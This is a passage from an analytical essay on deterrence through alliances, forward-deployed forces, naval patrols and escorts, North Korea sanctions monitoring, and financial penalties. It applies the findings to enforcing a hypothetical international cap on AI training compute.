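Only conditional deterrent pacts, whose promises have a definite trigger, reduced disputes overall, and the reduction was modest. Benson put the chance of a dispute per directed dyad-year at 0.63 per cent without a pact and 0.52 per cent with a conditional deterrent one. The effect was stronger for minor powers backed by a major power. Their yearly chance of suffering a violent challenge fell by 39 per cent, from 0.51 to 0.31 per cent.

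When Benson applied Leeds's broader category of defensive alliances to the years up to 2000, he no longer found the deterrent effect that she had. Johnson and Leeds had found one over almost the same period, so the answer seems to depend heavily on how researchers define a pact and build the comparison. Benson's own result held when he removed the 300 most influential observations from the years before 1945, but it was also sensitive to whether he included measures of geographical distance and of how similar the two states' foreign policies were.

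The 25 per cent increase for unconditional deterrent pacts also has two possible explanations, which Benson's figures cannot separate. A rival that fears a pre-emptive strike has a reason to strike first. Alternatively, states may sign such pacts only when war is already close, as Britain and Poland did a week before the German invasion.

The five partners in the imagined compute agreement could promise to halt chip sales if inspectors report a run above 10^26 operations, which is a conditional commitment. They could make an unconditional commitment by reserving the right to act whenever they believe the sixth state is preparing a breach. Or they could promise to consult and take whatever measures each considers appropriate. Negotiators tend to end up with this last kind of promise because everyone can sign it, but it had no detectable overall effect in Benson's data.

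Even the best type of promise might achieve little if its effect were no larger than Benson's average. Suppose the sixth state would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of breaking the rule each year. An 18 per cent reduction would lower that to 8.2 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach would fall from about 65 to about 57 per cent.

Peacetime preparation appears to strengthen an alliance's deterrent effect. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Leeds and her co-authors covering 1816 to 2000. A state whose alliance required a high level of peacetime military coordination was 23 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute than one whose alliance required little. They also found that an ally's military strength could partly make up for foreign-policy differences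 with the target in deterring challengers, and that shared views could partly make up for military weakness. Joint planning both makes a response more effective and gives rivals evidence that the allies mean to carry it out, and the 23 per cent figure does not show which matters more. Partners in a compute agreement could get both benefits by drafting their export orders together and rehearsing them.

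An alliance that fails to deter a challenge may still not make escalation more likely. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford (2022) examined disputes that began despite a defensive alliance. They argue that doubts about an ally's reliability invite challenges but also make the challenged state more willing to concede than to risk war. In a compute agreement, the equivalent would be the sixth state starting a run above the limit because it thinks the coalition is weak, and the partners quietly raising the limit to cover that run.

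### Why the successes are hard to count

Researchers cannot count successful deterrence directly. Leaders who decide against an attack seldom announce that a treaty changed their minds, and in the data that year looks the same as one in which nobody considered attacking. Researchers instead compare how often states are challenged with and without a pact, which is misleading if the states with pacts were in more danger to begin with.

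Pacts can appear to increase the risk of attack even when they reduce it, because threatened states are more likely to seek allies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 possible targets, 100 have dangerous neighbours and would face a 10 per cent chance of attack each year without a pact, while the other 900 would face a 1 per cent chance. Eighty of the 100 have a pact, compared with 90 of the 900, and every pact halves the risk. The 170 targets with pacts will suffer about 4.5 attacks a year, a rate of 2.6 per cent, while the 830 without will suffer about 10, a rate of 1.2 per cent. A researcher who compared only these rates would wrongly conclude that pacts double the risk.

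The error can also make alliances seem better at deterring attacks than they are. Governments may prefer to make promises that they do not expect to have to keep. If they choose safe partners, many allied states will be ones that nobody intended to attack, even without the alliances.

Most studies deal with this by adjusting for measurable factors, such as distance, relative power and earlier disputes. Campbell (2019) objects in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* that some of the most important causes cannot be measured well. A neighbour's aggressive intentions, for instance, lead a state to seek allies and also make an attack more likely. Doubts about whether a possible ally would come to a state's aid also affect both the decision to sign an alliance and the decision to attack.

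Campbell modelled the formation of alliances and the start of disputes together, allowing their unmeasured causes to be related. He found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression. The method needs at least one factor that affects conflict only by affecting whether states form an alliance. Such factors are hard to find, because most things that make a state want allies also give its rival information that could affect whether it starts a dispute. The paper is a doctoral candidate's preprint, and finding no average effect is compatible with deterrence in some pairs of states and provocation in others, as Morrow suggested. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an 18 per cent reduction as a measured causal effect.

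Selection also distorts the study of crises. A government that challenges a state protected by a powerful ally already knows about the alliance, so it is likely to be unusually determined or unusually doubtful that the ally will act. Threats made during the crisis may then look useless even if the alliance had earlier deterred every less determined rival.

Technology rules raise the same difficulty, since a state that would gain little from breaking them would comply anyway. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never tried to build a bomb, and many did not want one.

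### Forces abroad

Keeping an armoured brigade in another country for decades is more expensive than signing a treaty. If costly signals are more believable, stationed forces should deter better than words alone. They also deter by denial, because they limit what an attacker can achieve.

In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (2020), Frederick, Watts and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared the types and locations of American forces with the record of interstate disputes since the Second World War. Because the United States tends to send troops to dangerous places, they first modelled where it stations them and then estimated the effect of their presence. They found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, stationed in the same region as the state under threat but not necessarily on the front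 line. Air defence units also showed a consistent effect. They found little if any evidence that air and naval forces deterred. The research was sponsored by the US Army, which has an interest in findings that favour ground forces.

In general, the more mobile a force was, the weaker the evidence that it deterred. Frederick and his colleagues suggest that rivals may see a force that can leave quickly as a smaller commitment, or that the effect of mobile forces may be harder to measure. If commitment is the reason, a technology coalition should prefer measures that are slow to reverse, such as penalty laws and permanent monitoring sites, to statements that the next government can drop. If the effect is just harder to measure, the contrast between tanks and ships doesn't support that preference.

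The same team also studied about two dozen crises between 1946 and 2015 in which the United States rushed forces to support a threatened state. A little more than a quarter of these crises escalated to major clashes or war after the deployment, compared with about two-thirds of all international crises. None escalated after a ground deployment, and only one did after an air deployment. Escalation was also less common after naval deployments, though the difference was smaller.

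Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If each of 24 crises had a two-thirds chance of escalating, we would expect 16 to escalate, and the probability of seven or fewer doing so would be well below one in a thousand. A more serious problem is that the United States chose which crises to send ground forces to. Ground forces take a long time to move, and it could generally send them only where it already had bases and a large presence. It may also have stayed out of crises that were worsening too quickly. The existing US presence and the slower pace of these crises could have made escalation less likely whatever Washington did.

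Threatened states that received American deployments were no more likely to achieve their goals in a crisis than states without such support. Frederick and his colleagues conclude that crisis deployments are better at preserving the status quo than at reversing something a rival has already done. This fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, and it is discouraging for partners who hope to respond after a forbidden training run. A joint show of determination might keep a dispute over the run from growing but still leave the rival with the finished model.

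Two cases suggest how forces deterred adversaries. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the United States reinforced its troops in West Berlin and planned to strengthen its forces across Europe for the long term. Frederick and his colleagues think this helped change the Soviet view of American commitment, although it is difficult to separate the troops' effect from that of everything else Soviet leaders were weighing. In October 1994, Iraqi divisions moved towards Kuwait and the United States sent forces to the Gulf in Operation Vigilant Warrior. Iraq's archives, much of which researchers can now read, indicate that Saddam Hussein's government feared ground troops more than air strikes, because only ground troops could remove it from power.

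Iraq's reaction is hard to reproduce in a technology dispute. Saddam's government was weighing its own survival, whereas the five partners can threaten the sixth state only with the loss of chips and sales. The case does support the narrower point that rivals pay attention to what a particular measure can do to them. Halting sales of a chip the rival needs for its run would probably deter it more than broad sanctions on unrelated goods.

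### On an ally's soil or nearby

A protector can station troops in the country it has promised to defend, or keep them nearby and send them in if trouble starts. American advocates of "offshore balancing" go further and would keep most forces at home until they are needed. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) argue in *Being There* that a lasting deployment on an ally's territory shows that the protector takes its promise seriously. Forces nearby can also intervene, but they could be used elsewhere or not at all, so the rival is less sure what the protector intends. Keeping forces nearby therefore gives the protector more freedom of action but weakens deterrence somewhat.

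At RAND, Frederick and his colleagues found the best evidence of deterrence for heavy forces near the threatened state. Light ground forces inside that state went with more disputes, including fairly intense ones, though not with more wars. They suggest that rivals may probe such forces, or clash with them because the two sides operate close together. Light troops might also alarm a rival without being strong enough to stop it. However, the link with disputes depends heavily on one host country, Japan, so it may reflect Japan's particular disputes more than any general effect of light forces.

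The partners in a technology agreement would face a similar choice. They could station inspectors permanently at the sixth state's largest data centres, or keep a team abroad that would fly in when someone raised an alarm. Resident inspectors would show more commitment and notice more, but they would give the two sides more to quarrel about from day to day, such as access to a locked room or a faulty power meter.

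### Can a small force deter by dying?

A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack, but its losses are meant to draw its home state into the war. The best-known account is in Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, which discusses the garrison of West Berlin, about 7,000 Americans among some 12,000 Allied troops deep inside East Germany. The troops could not have held the city, but Schelling wrote that they could die there in a way that would make it impossible for their governments to let the matter rest. On this view, the garrison was a hand-tying signal because it made staying out of the war more painful for those governments than fighting.

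In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast reject the idea that a small force deters attack by acting as a tripwire. They give two reasons it may fail. First, the deaths of a few soldiers do not necessarily oblige a government to fight, since leaders can decide that a larger war would only add to the loss. Second, an attacker that moves quickly can take what it wants before help arrives, leaving the protector to accept the result or make a much greater effort to reverse it.

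Speed matters because a response deters less when the attacker keeps what it took, as the earlier comparison showed. Suppose a tripwire raises the chance of a response from 25 to 40 per cent, with the same gain of 10 and penalty of 20 as before. The tripwire would deter an attacker that expected the response to drive it out of the province, but not one that expected to keep the province.

Governments do not always stay and fight after losing troops. The bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 killed 241 American servicemen, and the Marines withdrew from the city within months. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Bill Clinton announced that US forces would leave Somalia. Neither force was guarding a treaty ally against invasion by another state, so these cases do not show how the United States would have reacted to an attack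 on West Berlin.

Berlin is also ambiguous evidence for tripwires. The Soviet Union never attacked the garrison, but the United States had more than 200,000 other troops in West Germany, backed by nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell what the garrison's 7,000 soldiers would have achieved alone. RAND's figures tend to support the sceptics, because heavy forces had the clearest effect and light ones did not. Gartzke and Kagotani's argument gives the defenders some support, since it implies that presence matters for reasons other than fighting strength. The most plausible reading is that a small force can help when the rival already believes a strong response is possible and doubts only whether it will come.

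Resident inspectors would work in a similar way. They could not prevent the sixth state from starting its run, but it would have to deceive or expel them, and every partner would notice an expulsion. North Korea expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002, days before it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The expulsion raised the alarm but did not produce a response strong enough to stop the nuclear programme. Expelled inspectors come home alive, so governments would feel even less pressure to act than they do after soldiers die. Partners could partly make up for this by agreeing in advance that an expulsion would halt chip sales, without a debate about whether a run had taken place.

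### Challenges short of war

Breaking a technology rule is more like a hostile act short of war than an invasion. Nobody dies, the rival can deny or reinterpret what it did, and partners may disagree about whether it was serious enough to justify a response. The benefits of alliances are less certain against such acts.

Benson separated violent challenges from nonviolent ones, such as threats and displays of force. Conditional pacts with a major power reduced violent challenges to minor powers, but he found no effect on nonviolent challenges, probably because a rival can threaten, harass and probe without triggering a promise to act after an attack. By contrast, minor powers with an unconditional deterrent pact from a major power faced hardly any nonviolent challenges, and pacts that let allies decide whether to help also coincided with fewer of them. Neither of these two types clearly reduced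 violence against minor powers. Major powers that held unconditional pacts with other major powers were 174 per cent more likely to suffer a violent attack.

Estonia had belonged to NATO for three years when cyberattacks disrupted its banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007. Estonian officials blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. NATO sent experts to help but did not treat the cyberattacks as an armed attack on a member, so it did not invoke its promise of collective defence.

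A compute rule with a sharp limit would invite the same behaviour. The sixth state could stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and continue training the model later under another name, or divide the work between two firms and insist that neither had passed 10^26. The same evasions would work at a lower limit. The partners could instead impose small, certain penalties for conduct that inspectors can observe before a breach, such as refusing a visit, misreporting a site's power use or moving chips without notice. Because each penalty would have a definite trigger, the partners would not need the broad licence to act on suspicion that was associated with more disputes in Benson's data.

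The military evidence applies more directly to another promise the coalition has to make, which is to protect its smallest partner if the sixth state threatens that partner for supporting the rule. The other four would then be protecting a weak state against a stronger one, the situation in which conditional pacts with major powers had their largest effect on violence. In Benson's data, however, those pacts did not reduce nonviolent pressure, and the retaliation the smallest partner is most likely to face is a mineral embargo. A promise that covered only armed attack would not cover this, so the other four would have to name the embargo in the text and say what they would pay when it began.

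## Ships: presence, escort and inspection

Governments that want to show a united front often start by sending ships. A warship can reach a distant coast within weeks and needs no host country, and a small partner can join by contributing a single vessel. RAND's 2020 study of American forces found little evidence that navies deter, but navies do several jobs, and a rival has different reasons to take each one seriously.

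States send warships near a rival to remind it that they could intervene, usually without specifying how. An escort stays beside a threatened vessel, so an attacker must get past a warship to reach its target. Patrols that search for forbidden cargo make smuggling easier to detect, and if their crews may lawfully board ships and hold the goods, they can also stop the rival from getting them. In the imagined compute agreement, the partners might sail a joint squadron past the sixth state's coast, escort the smallest partner's supply ships or search cargo ships for undeclared chips.

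### Showing the flag

In *Deterring Russia and Iran* (2023), Martini, Radin and colleagues at RAND examined whether short visits by warships and bombers deter adversaries. They reviewed earlier research, spoke with experts, ran a statistical analysis and did a case study of Ukraine, covering the areas of the American military commands for Europe and the Middle East. They found that short naval missions and bomber flights had no statistically significant effect on deterrence, and might even have made adversaries more likely to test how far they could go.

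Such missions may still have some effect. Noisy data could hide a small one, and the United States may have sent ships mainly when tensions with Russia or Iran were already high. The earlier research the team reviewed was more favourable to large deployments from outside the region and to those made during a crisis. The experts thought short visits were better at showing capability than commitment, and that an exercise's size and complexity mattered more than its frequency. Martini and his colleagues finished their work before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and did not revise it afterwards.

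Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* that ships make weak signals because the mobility that helps a navy win also makes its warnings harder to believe. If a battleship's guns were set in concrete on land, nobody who came within range could doubt that they would fire. On a ship, the same guns can threaten far more places, but the captain may withdraw to save the vessel or an admiral may need it elsewhere.

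In the earlier example from Aambø's model, a one-in-three chance of a response was enough to deter an attacker that would also lose its gain. If one ship guards five places and the attacker has no idea where it is, the chance of meeting it at any one of them is one in five, so the attacker goes ahead. Two ships in different places would raise the chance to two in five and deter it. But a rival can usually track surface warships, so it can wait until the ship leaves. Partners who publicise a patrol to show their resolve also make its departure easier to notice.

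Gartzke and Lindsay compared fleets between 1865 and 2011 with records of interstate disputes. States whose navies were large relative to their military spending received more diplomatic recognition and fought farther from home, but they also got into more disputes. States may build large navies because they expect to fight overseas, but Gartzke and Lindsay reply that this would not explain why other states are also more willing to fight them. Their figures describe whole fleets, so they are only indirect evidence of what a particular patrol does.

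### Joint sails in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters where the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia have rights to fish and drill. In April 2024, ships from Australia, Japan, the Philippines and the United States sailed together off the Philippines, and China's military announced its own patrols for the same day. The Philippines and its partners have repeated these joint sails many times since. *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea*, published by SCSPI, a Beijing think tank hostile to the American presence, described a significant increase in American exercises with allies in 2025, some centred on disputed reefs such as Scarborough Shoal.

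If this activity had discouraged China from pressing its claims, its coast guard might have patrolled less. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts the patrols from the position signals that ships broadcast. One vessel at one place on one day makes a ship-day. AMTI's *Eyes on the Prize* gives these totals for six locations:

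| Location | Ship-days in 2024 | Ship-days in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarborough Shoal | 516 | 1,099 |
| Sabina Shoal | 139 | 405 |
| Luconia Shoals | 364 | 257 |
| Vanguard Bank and the south-west | 351 | 240 |
| Second Thomas Shoal | 288 | 131 |
| Thitu Island | 281 | 51 |
| All six | 1,939 | 2,183 |

Patrols rose by about 13 per cent overall and shifted towards Scarborough and Sabina, where China confronts the Philippines most directly. The two accounted for 34 per cent of ship-days in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2025. AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026) counted 933 ship-days at Scarborough in the first half of 2026, or 156 a month, up from 90 a month a year earlier.

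These numbers contain no evidence that the joint sails reduced Chinese patrols, and they are not enough to show that the sails provoked them. Philippine government ships also came to Scarborough more often, averaging 43 ship-days a month in the first half of 2026, up from 30 a year earlier, and China may have been responding to them. The partners may also have sailed more because Chinese pressure was growing. Diplomacy explains some of the change in where Chinese ships patrolled. AMTI's *China Coast Guard Patrols in 2024* reports that the number of Chinese ships at Second Thomas fell after Beijing and Manila agreed in July 2024 to lower tensions there, and that much of the effort seems to have shifted to nearby Sabina.

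The counts are also minimums, because ships can switch off their signals and receivers miss some of them. AMTI attributed the apparent rise at Scarborough, from 376 ship-days in 2023 to 516 in 2024, mainly to changes in data quality. The later increases are much too large to dismiss on those grounds. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without the allied ships, so to estimate the effect of the allied sails, they would need to compare the weeks after each one with similar weeks when there were none.

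The coalition may be deterring construction rather than patrols. In May 2026 a six-by-six-metre floating platform appeared in the lagoon at Scarborough Shoal. Manila protested, Chinese officials called it a temporary research facility, and it was gone by mid-June. China has still not built a permanent structure or reclaimed land there. It may fear the Philippines' allies, or it may be content to control the shoal with its coast guard, which costs less and gives the allies nothing definite to respond to.

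China's patrols also show the limits of presence. Its coast guard was at Luconia Shoals, close to Malaysian oil and gas projects, on 359 days of 2024, yet AMTI found no sign that Malaysia, Indonesia or Vietnam was stopping such work. At Scarborough Shoal, by contrast, Chinese ships block access. *China's Expanding Control Over Scarborough Shoal* (Powell, 2025) describes them routinely keeping Philippine government vessels at least 25 nautical miles away. A ship that blocks a route has an effect whatever others believe about its owner's intentions.

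### Escorting threatened vessels

Escorts use the same logic to defend ships. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the United States put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under its flag and began escorting them through the Persian Gulf. An Iranian mine damaged one of them, the *Bridgeton*, on the first convoy. Several European governments then sent minesweepers. Iran generally avoided attacking the convoys openly, but it kept attacking unescorted ships, and in April 1988 another mine nearly sank an American frigate. The escorts seem to have affected how and whom Iran attacked more than whether it attacked.

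Escorts also commit the protector in a way a passing squadron does not, because if the rival rams or fires on the convoy, the warship's captain has to respond or visibly fail to. Small partners do not always want that commitment. When Chinese ships were obstructing Philippine supply runs to Second Thomas Shoal in 2024, American commanders said they could escort the boats if Manila asked, but Manila preferred to keep running the missions itself.

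An escort by the other four partners would help the smallest partner in the compute agreement against only some kinds of retaliation. It would not help if the sixth state refused to sell the smallest partner minerals, because there would be no ship to protect. If that partner bought replacements elsewhere and the sixth state's coast guard began to harass the ships carrying them, an escort would help a great deal.

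### Who may board a ship

A navy needs legal authority to stop cargo at sea. On the high seas, a merchant ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a foreign warship may board it without that state's consent only in a few situations, such as when the warship's crew has good grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy or slave trading, or has no nationality. Carrying missile parts or computer chips is not one of them. A coastal state has more authority over ships in its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, and the most over ships in its ports.

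In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, an unflagged freighter, in the Arabian Sea and found Scud missiles from North Korea hidden under sacks of cement. The search was lawful, but Yemen said it had bought the missiles, and American officials let the ship go because they concluded they had no clear right to seize the cargo.

Partly in response, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Its members promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials, as far as national and international law already allow. They share intelligence, rehearse interceptions and tighten their own laws. More than 100 states have endorsed its principles, though China has not. The initiative has no treaty or secretariat, and it creates no new right to board ships.

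The United States filled part of that gap by signing boarding agreements with eleven states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose flags many of the world's merchant ships fly. Some of these agreements treat silence as consent after a few hours. In the initiative's best-known success, in October 2003, the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya's secret nuclear programme. Libya renounced the programme two months later, but it had been negotiating since the spring, and American officials have disagreed about whether the diversion was an operation of the initiative.

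### Watching North Korea's trade

North Korea is the most thorough test of inspection at sea. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. By the end of 2017, it had widened them to ban coal exports and the transfer of goods to or from North Korean ships at sea, and to limit refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year. Every UN member must apply the sanctions. States must inspect North Korean cargo on their own territory, as Nichols noted in *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters*. On the high seas, they need the flag state's consent. A flag state that refuses must send the ship to port. If it neither consents nor sends the ship to port, the Council's sanctions committee can consider blacklisting the vessel.

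Since 2018, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and other countries have joined the United States in watching for illegal transfers, many of them using aircraft and warships operating from Japan. Their crews mostly photograph suspect ships without intervening. The pictures soon showed how much oil was getting past the limit. Newstalk ZB's *UN experts* reported an American count of 89 tanker deliveries in the first five months of 2018. Even if each tanker had been only a third full, the deliveries would have exceeded the limit for the whole year.

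From 2009 a Panel of Experts collected such evidence for the Council and published its findings. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate ended on 30 April. That October, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. The team uses its members' intelligence and public sources. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it told 35 countries what it had found and gave them a chance to respond. Some Council members feel that the team lacks the authority of a body the Council created, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

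The replacement team can publish evidence, but it cannot make the sanctions committee act. The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet* reported that the UN had added no ships to its blacklist since 2018, largely because China and Russia objected. North Korea has replaced the listed ships, and fewer than ten of the 160 vessels recorded in 2024 were on the list. In May 2026, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service complained in the *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) that seven ships nominated in December 2025 were still waiting to be listed.

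### What the watch stopped

States do sometimes intercept individual ships. The United States seized the North Korean freighter *Wise Honest* in 2019. South Korea held the cargo ship *Prada*, one of the seven nominated vessels, after it docked at Pyeongtaek in March 2026. The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (2026) described this as the country's first such action in more than two years. The ship had falsely claimed Guyana's flag in 2025 and often manipulated its position signals. Chinese port inspectors had cited it for 20 deficiencies in 2024 and Russian inspectors had cited it for 65 in 2025, but it sailed on both times. The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026) reported three more seizures, but the only evidence is an American memorandum that gives no names, dates or cargo and cites the seizures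 to justify continued aid to Cambodia.

These numbers are small compared with the traffic. Researchers for a Seoul human rights group counted large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports and found 3,756 in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to DZRH News' *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), a Reuters report. The count includes ships carrying lawful cargo, and more frequent images would raise it even if traffic stayed the same. But other measures also rose. Port calls abroad by sanctioned ships went from four to 25 over the same period, and Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* put suspected transfers between ships at 91 in 2025, the most in eleven years.

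The sanctions have probably reduced North Korea's coal exports much more than its refined oil imports. South Korean intelligence estimated that the country exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025 and imported more than seven times the permitted amount of refined oil, according to a lawmaker cited in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). The human rights group calls the coal figure a bare minimum, but China alone recorded imports of about 22 million tons in 2016, so the ban probably still suppresses most of the trade. For refined oil, seven times the limit is 3.5 million barrels, not far below the 4.5 million a year that American officials estimated North Korea was importing before the limits began.

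China's decision to close its ports to openly declared North Korean coal in 2017 probably did more than any patrol. A government can refuse cargo at its own docks without chasing ships, and smugglers then need false papers, transfers at sea and buyers willing to take the risk. But China did not enforce the ban consistently. Nichols described an October 2019 photograph of eight North Korean ships, several carrying coal, anchored off the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan. The UN panel was still working then, so its end cannot fully explain the violations.

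North Korea's arms trade with Russia is the clearest example of where inspection fails. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) reported that Russian-flagged ships made 49 deliveries between January and mid-December 2024, carrying as many as nine million rounds of ammunition. Four ships did most of the shipping, sailing between the North Korean port of Rajin and Russia's Far East at least 64 times from September 2023, according to Lloyd's List. Satellite images showed them loading, but the ports at both ends were closed to foreign inspectors. Russia was both the flag state and the customer, and it could veto any response by the Security Council.

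The shipments began about six months before the veto, so the loss of the panel did not cause them. MSMT argues that Russia closed the panel down because the panel had started to investigate. The team's members are Russia's opponents, but the timing fits their account. If MSMT is right, open monitoring worried Russia enough to make it use its veto, but not enough to make it stop buying shells.

Partners can penalise a ship without boarding it. *North Korea*, a guide from the insurer West P&I, warns owners that a vessel that calls at a North Korean port, or takes part in a transfer at sea linked to the country, may not enter any American port for 180 days, even under a new owner. This gives an owner with customers in Los Angeles a reason to comply, but has no such effect on the owner of a Russian freighter that never leaves the Sea of Japan.

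### What ships could reach in an AI supply chain

A coalition enforcing a compute rule against the United States or China would have less legal authority than the states watching North Korea. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council would not pass a mandatory ban on chip cargoes. The partners could write consent to boarding into the compute agreement, following the American boarding agreements. But a state that planned to break the rule could withdraw its consent or use ships under other flags, and blocking its ports by force would be an act of war.

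Advanced chips are also much harder to catch than coal. A bulk carrier holding 39,000 tons of coal at $100 a ton carries goods worth $3.9 million. The same money buys 130 advanced chips at $30,000 each. Installed in eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, they weigh roughly two tonnes and fit in a small part of one cargo aircraft. By weight alone, the servers for the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about a dozen flights by a large cargo aircraft. Smugglers have little reason to send such goods by sea, and a naval patrol cannot stop an aircraft from landing at the rival's airport.

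The rival may not need to import chips. It can rent them in a data centre abroad and send only its code and data over a cable. A government that wants to stop that training run can order the data centre's owner to close the account, which is faster than anything a navy could do. A patrol also would not affect a rival that already has its chips and needs only 87 days to finish the run.

Ships matter more for heavy power equipment than for the chips themselves. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes and normally cross oceans by sea, as do many turbines and generators. Partners could delay new data centres by refusing to load this equipment at their own ports, but they could not delay a run in an existing one. This would put more pressure on the United States, which imports most of its large transformers, than on China, which makes its own.

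The partners also depend on the sea. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and imports nearly all of its fuel, much of it as liquefied gas, of which it can store only a few weeks' supply. A rival could punish Taiwan for withholding chips by harassing gas tankers under the pretext of customs inspections. Escorts would protect both Taiwan and the factories that make the coalition's embargo possible, but each government that sent them would have to risk a clash with the rival's coast guard.

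## Financial penalties threatened by several states

Countries pay for most of what they buy abroad through banks, so governments can penalise a rival by ordering their own banks to refuse its money. They can do this within days, and it can block purchases that a naval patrol would miss because they don't travel by sea. In the imagined compute agreement, the five partners might threaten to freeze the foreign accounts of any company that trained a system above 10^26 operations, along with those of the state banks that financed it.

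### How the penalty reaches its target

The process starts when a government publicly lists a person, company or bank. Everyone under that government's law must then stop dealing with the listed party. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the main list and can add a name the same day. In the European Union, all 27 member governments must agree, so any one of them can delay a listing or bargain over it.

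Banks then do most of the enforcement by checking customers and payments against the lists. When they find a listed name, they must either freeze the money, which the owner still owns but cannot use, or refuse the payment. A bank that lets the payment through risks a heavy fine. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

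American law applied to BNP Paribas because the payments were in dollars. Suppose a buyer in the sixth state owes a Brazilian supplier $1 million. Their banks usually keep dollar accounts with large banks in New York, which clear the payment by lowering one balance and raising the other. If Washington bars the New York banks from serving the buyer's bank, the payment fails, even though neither the buyer nor the supplier is American. Payments in euros clear through European banks and the euro area's central banks, over which Washington has no such authority.

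Banks send most of their international payment instructions over SWIFT, a network based in Belgium and therefore subject to EU law. The United States had sanctioned Iran since 1979, but it needed European help to remove the country from SWIFT. Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes how the EU did this in the spring of 2012, in coordination with American efforts to isolate Iran's financial system.

Secondary sanctions extend penalties to foreign firms that have broken no law in their own country. In December 2023, President Joe Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handled payments for Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks became slower to accept Russian business. Firms often avoid more trade than the law requires. Early and Peterson argue in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* that the more often and more severely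 the United States punishes violators, the less third countries trade with its targets.

| Step | What the United States can do alone | What requires other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Bind people and firms under American law | Bind firms elsewhere |
| Freezing | Hold assets in American banks | Hold assets in Europe or Japan |
| Clearing | Refuse dollars | Refuse euros, pounds or yen |
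| Payment messages | Put pressure on SWIFT | Order SWIFT to disconnect a bank |
| Secondary sanctions | Threaten foreign firms with the loss of dollars | Keep their home states from shielding them |

Financial penalties leave gaps even when many states cooperate. The Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group, claims that 200 smaller Russian banks were still connected to SWIFT in 2025 and could make payments abroad through the Bank of China and others.

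The partners would have much less power if the United States were the sixth state. They could deny it euros and freeze its assets in their own banks. But the dollar is on one side of almost nine in ten currency trades worldwide, and the partners' banks need dollars every day, so the United States could hurt them more easily than they could hurt it.

### How a leader gathers partners

Every partner would prefer the others to bear the loss of business. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, explains that one state usually organises the sanctions and persuades the others to join by promising a reward, such as aid, or threatening a punishment, such as a trade penalty. The others join if they believe the promise or the threat.

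Martin argues that a leading state can limit its own options, and so become more believable, by choosing sanctions that are expensive for itself or by working through an international institution. In her 99 cases since 1945, costly sanctions coincided with high levels of cooperation. Her estimates were too imprecise to predict how many states would join in a given case. She also warns that the data may omit sanctions that never happened because no state was willing to lead them.

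Martin's *Coercive cooperation* includes a case study of the American embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In 1982, the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them join its sanctions over martial law in Poland. Meanwhile, American companies lobbied to loosen the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. The allies had little reason to think Washington would escalate, and Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions that November.

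### Whether more partners help

Martin's findings are about why states join sanctions. Early research on whether the target then gives way was discouraging. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, pointed out that at least four studies had found the least cooperation among the sanctioning states in the most successful cases. To find out why, he analysed 110 cases from a dataset covering 1914 to 1990, compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott.

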